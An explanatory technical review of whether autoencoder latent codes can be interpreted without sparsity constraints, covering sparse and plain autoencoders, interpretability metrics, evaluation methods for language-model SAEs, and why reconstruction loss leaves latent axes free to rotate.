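# Are autoencoder latent codes interpretable without sparsity constraints?

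## Autoencoders and what a sparsity constraint adds

An autoencoder is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. It needs no labelled data because each input serves as its own target. People use autoencoders to compress images, find groups in data, spot anomalies and, since about 2023, look inside language models. This last use depends on a person being able to pick out one of the numbers and say what it stands for. Autoencoders built for this nearly always have a sparsity constraint, which forces most of the numbers to be zero for any one input. It is much less clear how well a person could interpret the numbers without that constraint.

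The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries (for a small greyscale image, one entry per pixel) and produces a vector $z$ with $m$ entries. The whole of $z$ is the code for that input, and each entry of $z$ is a latent. The second half, the decoder, turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{x} = g(z).$$

In the simplest case $f$ multiplies the input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds an offset, and passes each result through a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Deeper encoders stack several such steps. Training adjusts the weights of both halves together so as to lower a loss averaged over the training examples. The usual loss is the squared reconstruction error,

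$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

A plain autoencoder is trained only to lower reconstruction error, with no limit on how many latents may be active at once. The loss has no term for individual latents. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, showed that minimising reconstruction error amounts to maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, a measure of how much information the code contains about the input. A low loss is therefore good evidence that the information is somewhere in the code, but it doesn't show which latent holds it, or whether any single latent does.

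Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older statistical method related to the autoencoder. It treats each input as a point and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Keeping each point's coordinates along only the first few gives a short description with the smallest squared error of any linear description of that length. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, describe the autoencoder as a generalisation of PCA, since a nonlinear network can fit a curved surface to the points, while PCA fits a flat one. When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the two methods find the same flat surface, but not necessarily the same directions within it. Vincent and colleagues note in a footnote that the autoencoder's directions will generally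 differ from the principal components and may not be at right angles to each other.

### Why a perfect copy is useless

If the code has at least as many latents as the input has entries, the network can reach zero error by passing the input straight through. With a linear encoder and $m = d$, any invertible encoder matrix gives zero error if the decoder applies its inverse. A squashing function such as the sigmoid does not prevent this, because small enough weights keep its inputs in the range where the curve is nearly straight.

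A network that copies its input reconstructs television static as accurately as handwritten digits, so its weights hold no information about digits. The survey *Representation Learning* (2012) states the aim as low error on new examples of the same kind and high error on most other inputs. To achieve this, the loss or the architecture has to prevent or penalize copying.

Autoencoders are traditionally constrained by a bottleneck, a code with fewer latents than the input has entries ($m < d$). Such an autoencoder is called undercomplete, and one with $m > d$ is called overcomplete. An image of 784 pixels cannot pass unchanged through 30 latents, so the network has to exploit regularities, such as the fact that pixels along a pen stroke are dark together. But Bank and colleagues point out that even a single latent can be enough to reconstruct the training images if the encoder and decoder are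 powerful, because the encoder can assign each image a serial number and the decoder can use that number to look up the image. The code would then retain everything about the training set, but its one latent would mean nothing.

Vincent and colleagues left the code alone and changed the task. Their denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy $\tilde{x}$ of the input, and the loss compares its output with the undamaged original:

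$$L = \|x - g(f(\tilde{x}))\|_2^2 .$$

Vincent and colleagues damaged inputs by adding Gaussian noise to every entry, by setting a random fraction of entries to zero, or by setting a random fraction to the minimum or maximum value. Copying the input now fails because it would copy the damage too. To fill in a blanked-out pixel, the network must have learned how that pixel depends on others. This also works for overcomplete codes, and it doesn't limit how many latents are active at once. In their experiments, single-layer denoising autoencoders developed edge detectors on patches of natural images and stroke detectors on digits, while ordinary autoencoders did not. The comparison was qualitative, based on looking at pictures of the weights, but it is an early sign that sparsity is not the only way to get latents a person can recognise.

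Two further remedies constrain the code through the loss. A contractive autoencoder penalises the encoder's sensitivity to small changes in the input, so the code keeps only the variations that matter for reconstruction. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, typically a mean and a spread for each latent. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for how far this distribution departs from a fixed prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero for every latent.

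### Limiting the active latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has an overcomplete code and prevents copying by keeping most of it at zero. There are two common ways to do this. The older one adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the latents, to the loss:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i| .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Each unit of activity costs the same however small the latent already is, so a latent that improves the reconstruction by less than its price goes all the way to zero. (A penalty on the squares would fade away near zero and leave many latents small but active.)

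The L1 penalty also affects latents that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that it shrinks every positive latent towards zero, which biases the reconstruction. The network can also halve a latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the latent and doubling the matching decoder weights. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevented this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

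The other method does without a penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, computed all the latents, kept the $k$ largest, set the rest to zero, and reconstructed the input from what was left. In the version that Gao and colleagues applied to language models,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's weight matrix and $b_{\text{pre}}$ an offset. The loss is once more the bare squared error; the sparsity sits in the architecture. TopK lets the experimenter choose the number of active latents directly, it avoids the shrinkage, and in Gao and colleagues' tests it gave better reconstructions than ReLU with L1 at the same level of sparsity.

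The constraint is only effective when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial again as $k$ approaches the width of the input, as Gao and colleagues observe. Within the useful range, $k$ affects what kind of pattern a latent picks up. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found that $k = 100$ gave very local fragments, too primitive for a simple classifier to use, while $k = 40$ gave longer strokes. They judged the code too sparse at $k = 10$.

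Strong sparsity can leave latents unused, or "dead", because a latent that never enters the top $k$ receives no training signal. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting at $k = 100$ and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures, and that 7 per cent died in their largest autoencoder with them. An SAE's stated size can therefore overstate how many latents there are to interpret.

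Some earlier sparse autoencoders used a different penalty, which pushes each latent's average activity over the dataset towards a low target such as 0.05. Makhzani and Frey object that this does not make the code for any particular input sparse. Every latent could be active on the same 5% of inputs and inactive on the rest, and still meet the target. Researchers now use "sparse autoencoder" to mean one in which few latents are active for each input.

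### Sparse data and sparse codes

The word "sparse" can describe the data or the code. Data are sparse when each input contains only a few of the many factors (the underlying variables that generate the data, such as the topics of a text or the objects in a scene) found across the dataset. A code is sparse when few latents are nonzero for any one input. The person training the autoencoder can choose how sparse the code is, but not how sparse the data are.

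The case for SAEs rests on their codes matching the structure of the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that SAEs have many latents but activate only a few at a time because all the text on the internet spans a great many concepts, while one sentence contains very few.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set suffice for any given image. Separately, they added to the squared error a penalty on codes that spread their activity over many coefficients (their word for latents). They tested the method on artificial images assembled from known, seldom-active components: single pixels, striped gratings, and small, non-orthogonal wave patterns. It recovered the components every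 time, though the images had been built to satisfy the sparsity assumption.

The sparsity of an autoencoder's code need not match the sparsity of the factors behind the data. For example, each news headline is about only two or three topics out of thousands. A plain autoencoder with 50 latents has far too few to give each topic its own, and nothing in the loss discourages it from using all 50 for every headline. A photograph of a face, by contrast, always has a pose, a direction of light and an age. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 5$ will still switch on at most five latents per photograph, and to do so it will have to divide these continuous factors into pieces, whether or not they have natural divisions.

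Vincent and colleagues wrote in 2010 that "dense compressed representations tend to entangle information", meaning that changing one aspect of the input changes every latent. They expected sparse codes to be easier to interpret. They gave this as one of several reasons for studying sparse codes and offered no measurement to support it. Their remark also combines density and compression, but a code can be dense without being compressed. This makes it harder to know which property to blame when a code is unreadable.

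### Raw data and language-model activations

The question of whether latents are readable comes up for two different kinds of input. One is raw data, such as the pixels of an image or the measured activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. A biologist who trains an autoencoder on gene expression hopes the latents will reveal something about cells. With images, researchers can often check by generating pictures from factors they have set themselves and seeing whether any latent follows an object's colour or position.

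The other kind of input comes from inside another network. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long vector of numbers called activations. Researchers collect these vectors over a large body of text and train an autoencoder on them, leaving the language model unchanged. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the method now in general use, in which the autoencoder converts a vector of width $D$ into a sparse code of much larger width $K$. To interpret a latent, researchers gather the inputs that activate it most strongly, or they alter the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction and observe how the output changes.

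Researchers give sparse autoencoders a wide code because they hypothesize that language models store more concepts than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions. This hypothesis, called superposition, would explain why a single neuron often responds to many concepts at once. Nobody has a list of the true factors behind a model's activations to check latents against, so the evidence about them has to come from descriptions, predictions and interventions.

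### From bottleneck networks to language models

*Representation Learning* traces the autoencoder to work by Yann LeCun in 1987 and by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp in 1988. The early networks were used to reduce the number of dimensions, so they had bottlenecks, and their codes were dense.

Sparse coding developed separately, in the study of vision. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. They fitted 192 image patterns to small patches of ten nature photographs under the same demands for accuracy and sparseness, and the great majority of the patterns became localised, oriented edges much like those the cells prefer. Principal components of such patches instead spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field's method had to search for the best coefficients for each image, a step that a sparse autoencoder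 replaces with one pass through an encoder.

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov made deep bottleneck autoencoders practical by training them one layer at a time before fine-tuning the whole network. One of theirs compressed 784-pixel images of digits into 30 numbers and reconstructed them much more accurately than 30 principal components could. Over the next seven years, researchers developed sparse, denoising and variational versions, mostly to prepare features for a classifier or to generate new data.

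Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models in 2023. That year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported latents that were more interpretable, by an automated score, than those from comparable methods. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 per cent of the 34 million latents were dead, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

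Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance. One of the two found the same for steering a model towards such a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAEs a lower priority. Peng and colleagues hold that SAEs remain powerful for finding concepts that nobody thought to name beforehand. The baselines they list include classifiers on the language model's own activations, prompting and finetuning, but not a plain autoencoder.

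## What it means for a latent code to be interpretable

Peng and colleagues call a latent interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Other people use the word more loosely. A biologist may call a code interpretable because a classifier can recover the cell type from it, or because a plot of many codes shows the cell types as separate clouds. At least four different claims go by the name:

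- Single latents: each latent has one meaning, so a person can read the code one number at a time.
- Directions: some weighted sum of the latents has one meaning, even if no latent has one by itself.
- Readout: a model trained on labelled examples can recover the factors from the whole code.
- Layout: the arrangement of many inputs' codes, such as clusters or a curve, makes sense to a person.

A latent is a direction that puts all its weight on one coordinate, so if a latent has one meaning, some direction does too. A direction that combines several latents can have one meaning even if none of those latents does. A readout can also recover a property that no direction captures. Suppose a lamp is on in exactly those pictures where two latents have the same sign. The two signs determine whether the lamp is on, but no weighted sum of the latents separates the lit pictures from the unlit ones.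 For this reason, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, rank readouts from simplest to most complex: a cut-off on one latent, a cut-off on a weighted sum of all the latents, and a combination of several such cut-offs.

### Scores for known factors

When researchers know the factors behind the data, they can quantify some of these claims. Ridgeway and Mozer use three properties. A code is modular if each latent carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor is tied to one or a few latents, and explicit if a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the value of each factor from the code.

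Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, turned the three into a set of scores called InfoMEC. For modularity and compactness they start from a table with one row per factor and one column per latent. Each entry is the share of the uncertainty about factor $s_i$ that disappears once latent $z_j$ is known:

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i; z_j)}{H(s_i)} .$$

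Here $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor before anyone looks at the code. After dropping latents that hardly vary, they ask of each column how much of its total sits in its largest entry. With $n$ factors and $m$ latents, the modularity score is

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\max_i \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}}{\sum_i \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}} - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}} .$$

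Subtracting and dividing by the terms in $1/n$ stretches the score so that it runs from 0, when every latent is equally informative about every factor, to 1, when each latent is informative about only one. The compactness score does the same for rows:

$$\mathrm{InfoC} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\max_j \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}}{\sum_j \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}} - \frac{1}{m}}{1 - \frac{1}{m}} .$$

Explicitness uses the whole code at once. Hsu and colleagues fit a linear model that predicts each factor from all the latents, and measure how far it reduces the prediction loss compared with a model that ignores the code:

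$$\mathrm{InfoE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - \frac{H_{\mathcal{V}}(s_i \mid z)}{H_{\mathcal{V}}(s_i \mid \varnothing)}\right).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest loss a linear model can reach, with the code ($z$) or without it ($\varnothing$). For a continuous factor, the bracket equals $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression explains.

InfoM bears on the claim about single latents and InfoE on the claim about readouts, and a high score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other. If two latents both copy an object's colour and nothing in the code records its position, InfoM is a perfect 1 but InfoE is 0.5. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, reports an experiment in which modularity and compactness were high although explicitness was minimal. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) gives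 the opposite case, in which an encoder copies all the factors into every part of the code, so the code is fully explicit but not at all modular.

Hsu and colleagues rank compactness last. When there are more latents than factors, a code that uses every latent cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, and a person can more easily work with two latents that both encode colour than with one that encodes colour and position together.

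### The same code turned by 45 degrees

A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose each picture shows an object that is red or blue and on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally common. Let $s_1$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and $s_2$ be $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right. The two factors are independent, and each has variance 1.

One autoencoder might produce the axis-aligned code $z_1 = s_1$, $z_2 = s_2$, for which all three scores are 1. Another might produce the same code with its axes turned by 45 degrees:

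$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The correlation between $z_1$ and colour is now $1/\sqrt{2}$, so $z_1$ explains half the variance of colour. It also explains half the variance of position, and so does $z_2$ for both factors. Mutual information gives the same fraction here. In half the pictures $z_1$ is $0$, which leaves it open whether the object is red and on the right or blue and on the left. In the other half $z_1$ settles both factors. Every entry of the table is therefore $1/2$, and

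$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}}{1 - \frac{1}{2}} = 0 .$$

Compactness also falls to 0, but explicitness stays at 1 because a linear readout can undo the rotation exactly, with $s_1 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $s_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

Each of these two formulas also gives a direction with one meaning. A rotation changes no distances, so it preserves the layout too. The four kinds of picture are still at the corners of a square, now standing on one corner. The rotated code therefore satisfies the claims about directions, readout and layout, but it fails the claim about single latents as badly as a code can.

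The variances are the same for any two independent factors of equal variance, binary or not. Smaller rotations harm interpretability less. After a rotation of 20 degrees, a latent explains 88 per cent of one factor's variance and 12 per cent of the other's, and many people would be content to name it after the first.

### Judging latents when nobody knows the factors

When the underlying factors are unknown, researchers most often judge a latent by the inputs that activate it most strongly. These can mislead, because they may be much clearer than the other inputs that activate it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability without Explanations*, measured the difference with an odd-one-out test. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that do not, even if the person can't put the difference into words. The judge sees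 four short texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and must pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On 105 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, human judges were right 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the four texts came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. The judges were the researchers themselves, though a language model given the same test ranked the latents similarly (a correlation of 0.83).

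In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. When four were strong examples and one was weak, the language model found the odd one 51 per cent of the time. When four were weak and one was strong, its accuracy was about 13 per cent, which is worse than chance. If each latent measured a single quantity, the task should be about as hard both ways. The strong examples of many latents probably share a specific feature, while the weak ones are more varied. A description based on the top examples would then fit those examples but might not fit the rest. The most interpretable latents did better, with accuracies above 75 per cent even at low activation.

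This test needs inputs on which the latent is off. In a plain autoencoder, a latent may be nonzero for every input and range from large negative to large positive values, so the tester has to compare inputs that give it low, middle and high values instead.

### Moving one latent at a time

With images, a researcher can also change one latent in steps, hold the others fixed and decode each result. The resulting series of images is called a latent traversal. In the rotated code above, a traversal of $z_1$ would change colour and position together, so a viewer could see that the latent mixes them.

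Traversals have weaknesses, however. They show what the decoder does with a latent, and the decoder may not produce sensible output for unusual combinations of values. Hsu and colleagues found that one earlier method's decoder often produced poor images when latents were changed in this way. Traversals also hide interactions between latents, because they hold the other latents fixed.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether traversals and sets of examples let people tell an interpretable code from an uninterpretable one. They compared a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose latents were the true factors, each with five latents. Participants saw an image or a curve and judged whether a given latent was low, medium or high, using either traversals or grouped examples. Neither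 method clearly separated the models. On curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line, people who used examples were right 81 per cent of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65 per cent for the true factors, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Interviews suggested this was because participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent did, and the plain autoencoder's extreme examples were so alike that matching was easy. The true factors included a rotation and a phase, whose lowest and highest values look almost identical.

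A different task worked much better, in which participants got a slider for every latent and had to turn one image into another. On images of simple shapes, they completed 15 per cent of the trials with the plain autoencoder and 75 per cent with the true factors. People who understood the sliders knew which to move and in which direction, while the others used trial and error. The task tests whether someone can use the whole code, which is closer to what a reader of a code wants than a caption for each latent. It would probably be impractical with thousands of latents.

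### Descriptions and interventions

Sparse autoencoders for language models have too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers use another language model to describe them. They give it texts that activate a latent, and it writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts, and the automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations. Depending on the version, the model predicts either the strength of the activation at each token or only whether a text or a highlighted token activates the latent.

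A description can be fluent, score well and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the top-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a language model. On average, 64 per cent of the cases that a description picked out really activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered half of the cases that did. The paper also shows that a description can get a perfect score, with high probability, when only half of what it covers activates the neuron. Imagine a latent that responds to street names in Paris and a description that reads "French street names". If the texts used for scoring happen to contain no streets in Lyon, every prediction will be right. These were neurons and not autoencoder latents, but the weakness lies in the scoring, which works the same way for both. (How well such scores separate good codes from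 bad is a matter of dispute.)

A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no single meaning, the model may have described it badly, or the latent's meaning may be hard to put in a sentence.

All of these methods except traversals rely on correlation, because they record when a latent is active. Interventions instead test how the latent affects the language model's output. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scored descriptions by how well they accounted for these effects, and found that this explained some latents that the other scores missed. For example, a latent that makes the model more likely to predict a certain kind of next word may be active in texts with little in common.

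A failed intervention is weaker evidence. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that if a concept lies along a curved surface and a latent covers one patch of it, changing that latent alone moves the activations off the surface. The model may then behave oddly even though the latent has a clear meaning within its patch.

### Factors that go round in a circle

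A single latent cannot represent some factors well. An object's orientation wraps around at 360 degrees, so a single latent has to put 359 and 1 far apart. Ridgeway and Mozer prefer two latents, $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, which keep similar orientations close together. They use this case to argue that compactness should not be part of the definition of a good code.

The other scores also work poorly for this code. Each of the two latents encodes only orientation, so the code is perfectly modular, but neither latent alone determines the angle. The sine, for example, is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees. Together, the two latents determine the angle exactly. But if orientations are spread evenly and the linear readout predicts $\theta$ as a number, $R^2$ is only $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, because no linear function of the latents can reproduce the jump from 360 degrees back to 0. If the readout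 predicts the sine and cosine instead, $R^2$ is 1. The explicitness score therefore depends on how the researcher represents the factor.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because, whichever way the axes point, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. By grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days of the week and the months lie in calendar order. Someone who read the latents one by one could describe each of them without noticing the circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles for sums such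 as "two days after Monday".

People can also read too much into a layout. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between neighbouring days on the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B mean something, such as Monday evening. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activations along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The time of day is in the activations, but the part of it that lies along the circle has almost no effect on the model's answer.

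Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents weekdays as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. They note that weekdays are discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently. Their experiments were on a language model's own activations, but anyone who reads a curve off a plot of autoencoder codes also risks mistaking separate states for a continuum.

### Are single latents a fair test of a plain autoencoder?

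On one view, a latent code can be interpretable even if its individual axes are not. Rotating the code by 45 degrees removes no information that a decoder could need, so penalizing it for the angle of its axes means judging it on a property it was not trained to have. Fairer tests are whether factors can be read out of the code and whether its layout makes sense. Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that even for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the basic unit of interpretation should be a geometric object rather than an individual direction.

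Evidence from image classifiers partly supports this. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the image regions where each unit of a network was most active with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "wheel". They then rotated a layer of 256 units at random. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80 per cent. Training had aligned units with concepts, although its objective did not require this. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the comparison on layers with no activation function (a function, such as ReLU, that is applied to each unit separately). Rotating these layers did not reduce the number of interpretable units, and in one network it increased the number. These layers also had far fewer units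 that matched a concept before rotation.

If this carries over to autoencoders, individual latents are worth examining when the encoder ends in a ReLU, but there is little reason to expect them to be easier to interpret than other directions when it ends in a linear step.

The other answer is that the test is fair because it matches what people want from the code. To find a meaningful direction in a code of 50 latents, someone has to choose among rotations with 1,225 independent angles. Labels make this easy, but a person with labels already knows which concept to look for. To find concepts that nobody has named yet, a person needs latents that are readable without rotation. A plain code that can only be read with labels may be useless for this, even if it holds the same information as a readable one.

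How easily a person can read a code also depends on how many latents they must consider at once. Ross and colleagues suspect that a code with 100 dimensions may exceed human working memory unless a person needs to consider only a few of them at a time. A plain autoencoder could give every latent one clear meaning and still require the reader to consider all 100 values for each input. A sparse code has fewer active latents per input, an advantage that none of the InfoMEC scores measure.

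## Why reconstruction alone does not fix the latent axes

In the example of the coloured objects, a decoder can rebuild the pictures from the rotated code exactly as well as from the axis-aligned one. Something similar holds for any plain autoencoder, which gives a general reason to doubt that its latents will each have one meaning. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Reconstruction loss depends only on what comes out of the decoder, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss.
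2. If an encoder changes its code in a reversible way, a suitable decoder can reverse the change and produce the same outputs.
3. Almost all reversible changes mix the latents with one another.
4. Nothing else in the network or the training procedure favours the unmixed codes.

The first three premises imply that a huge family of codes shares the lowest possible loss, and that very few of these codes are axis-aligned. They don't determine which code a real training run will reach. That depends on the last premise, an empirical claim that doesn't hold for every autoencoder.

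### Linear autoencoders

The mathematics is simplest when the encoder and decoder are each a single matrix. Let $X$ hold the training data, one example per column, centred on zero. The encoder $W_1$ turns each example into $m$ latents, and the decoder $W_2$ turns the latents back into an example. The loss is

$$L = \|X - W_2 W_1 X\|^2 .$$

Now take any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $G$, and replace the encoder with $GW_1$ and the decoder with $W_2G^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

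$$(W_2 G^{-1})(G W_1)X = W_2 W_1 X .$$

For example, suppose every input has three entries and the third is always the sum of the other two. One encoder simply keeps the first two entries, $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, and its decoder outputs $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$. The input $(3, 1, 4)$ gets the code $(3, 1)$, and the decoder returns $(3, 1, 4)$. Another encoder uses the sum and the difference, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, which corresponds to

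$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same input now gets the code $(4, 2)$. The new decoder outputs half the sum of the latents, half their difference, and the first latent unchanged, which gives $3$, $1$ and $4$ again. Both autoencoders have zero loss on every input of this kind. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent factors, each latent depends on one factor in the first code and on both factors in the second.

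Sums and differences are only one choice of $G$. With 50 latents, $G$ has 2,500 entries, and almost any values allow the same reconstruction. As with the 45-degree rotation, the code's explicitness is the same for every such $G$, but its modularity can fall from 1 to 0.

The loss does determine the principal subspace, the flat surface that the autoencoder shares with PCA, as Bourlard and Kamp showed in 1988. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, added that the loss has no other minima in which training could get stuck. The minimum determines the product $W_2W_1$ but not the individual matrices. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to arrive at a rather "random" looking $G$, with the work spread evenly over the latents. They thought this was the main reason earlier experimenters had not noticed the connection with PCA.

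Bourlard and Kamp also showed that passing the latents through a sigmoid changes little if the output layer stays linear. Every reconstruction is still a weighted sum of $m$ fixed patterns, so the reconstruction error cannot be lower than that of the first $m$ principal components. The network can get arbitrarily close to that error by keeping the sigmoid's inputs in its nearly linear range, where $G$ is again free.

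### Weight decay leaves the rotation free

In practice people often train with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, worked out what this does to the symmetry. Their loss is

$$L_\sigma = \|X - W_2W_1X\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2\right).$$

With one input and one latent, the encoder and decoder are single numbers, and any pair whose product is 1 reconstructs the input perfectly. Weight decay penalizes the sum of their squares, which is 2 for $(1, 1)$ and 4.25 for $(2, 0.5)$, so it rules out needless stretching. But rotating or reflecting a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, so weight decay does not rule out the sum-and-difference code once both latents are divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

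Kunin and colleagues proved that rotations and reflections are the only freedom left. At the minimum, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and the code for an input $x$ is

$$z = O D U^\top x .$$

Here $U^\top x$ lists the input's principal components, $D$ shrinks each of them, and $O$ is an arbitrary rotation or reflection. The shrinking factor for component $i$ is $\sqrt{1 - \lambda/\sigma_i^2}$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the squared data values along that component. Components with $\sigma_i^2$ below $\lambda$ disappear from the code.

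The matching decoder, $W_2 = UDO^\top$, has the form of a singular value decomposition, so a few lines of code can recover the principal directions $U$ from the trained decoder. The individual latents still do not correspond to these directions, because $O$ mixes the components.

Kunin and colleagues started from a 2018 paper, which reported that the decoder's singular vectors match the principal directions. The plain loss gives no reason to expect this, but they looked at the code and found that the training had included weight decay. In their own test, they trained linear autoencoders with nine latents on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The singular vectors matched the principal directions, up to sign, only with weight decay on both matrices, and not with the plain loss or the linear equivalent of a denoising loss.

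### Unequal penalties fix the axes slowly

An equal penalty on every latent does not distinguish one latent from another. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) makes the penalties unequal, with $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2 < \dots < \lambda_m$. It proves that at the minimum each latent follows exactly one principal component, with the highest-variance component in the latent with the smallest penalty, the next in the latent with the second smallest, and so on. Only the signs remain free, and there are no other local minima.

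However, reaching this minimum can take a very long time. With two latents, the loss looks like a circular valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes very gently. Gradient descent quickly drops into the valley, finding the principal subspace, then moves slowly along the floor towards the correct angle. The larger the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature, the slower the convergence, and Bao and colleagues showed that this ratio grows quickly as latents are added.

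They found the same problem in a version of nested dropout, a method that switches off every latent after a randomly chosen one, which forces the early latents to carry the most information. With $m$ latents, the ratio is at least $8(m-1)^2$, or about 2,900 for 20 latents and 317,000 for 200.

In experiments on digit images with 20 latents, the equal penalty did not align the latents, as the theory predicts. The unequal penalties and nested dropout aligned them, but slowly. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, neither method came even moderately close to aligning large codes within 50,000 passes through the data. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, sped up alignment but did not solve the problem for large codes.

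The reconstruction error has already levelled off by the slow stage and barely changes during it, so someone who stops training at that point has no sign that the latents would have kept rotating. Bao and colleagues also devised a faster method, which adds a small rotation to every training step. It works because the rotation is chosen to align the axes and does not affect the reconstruction.

### When a principal component is a factor

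Even a perfectly aligned code of this kind is only as interpretable as the principal components. These match the factors only if the factors are uncorrelated, each factor moves the input along its own straight line, those lines are at right angles, and no two factors account for the same amount of variance. If two factors do, any rotation of that pair is an equally good set of principal components.

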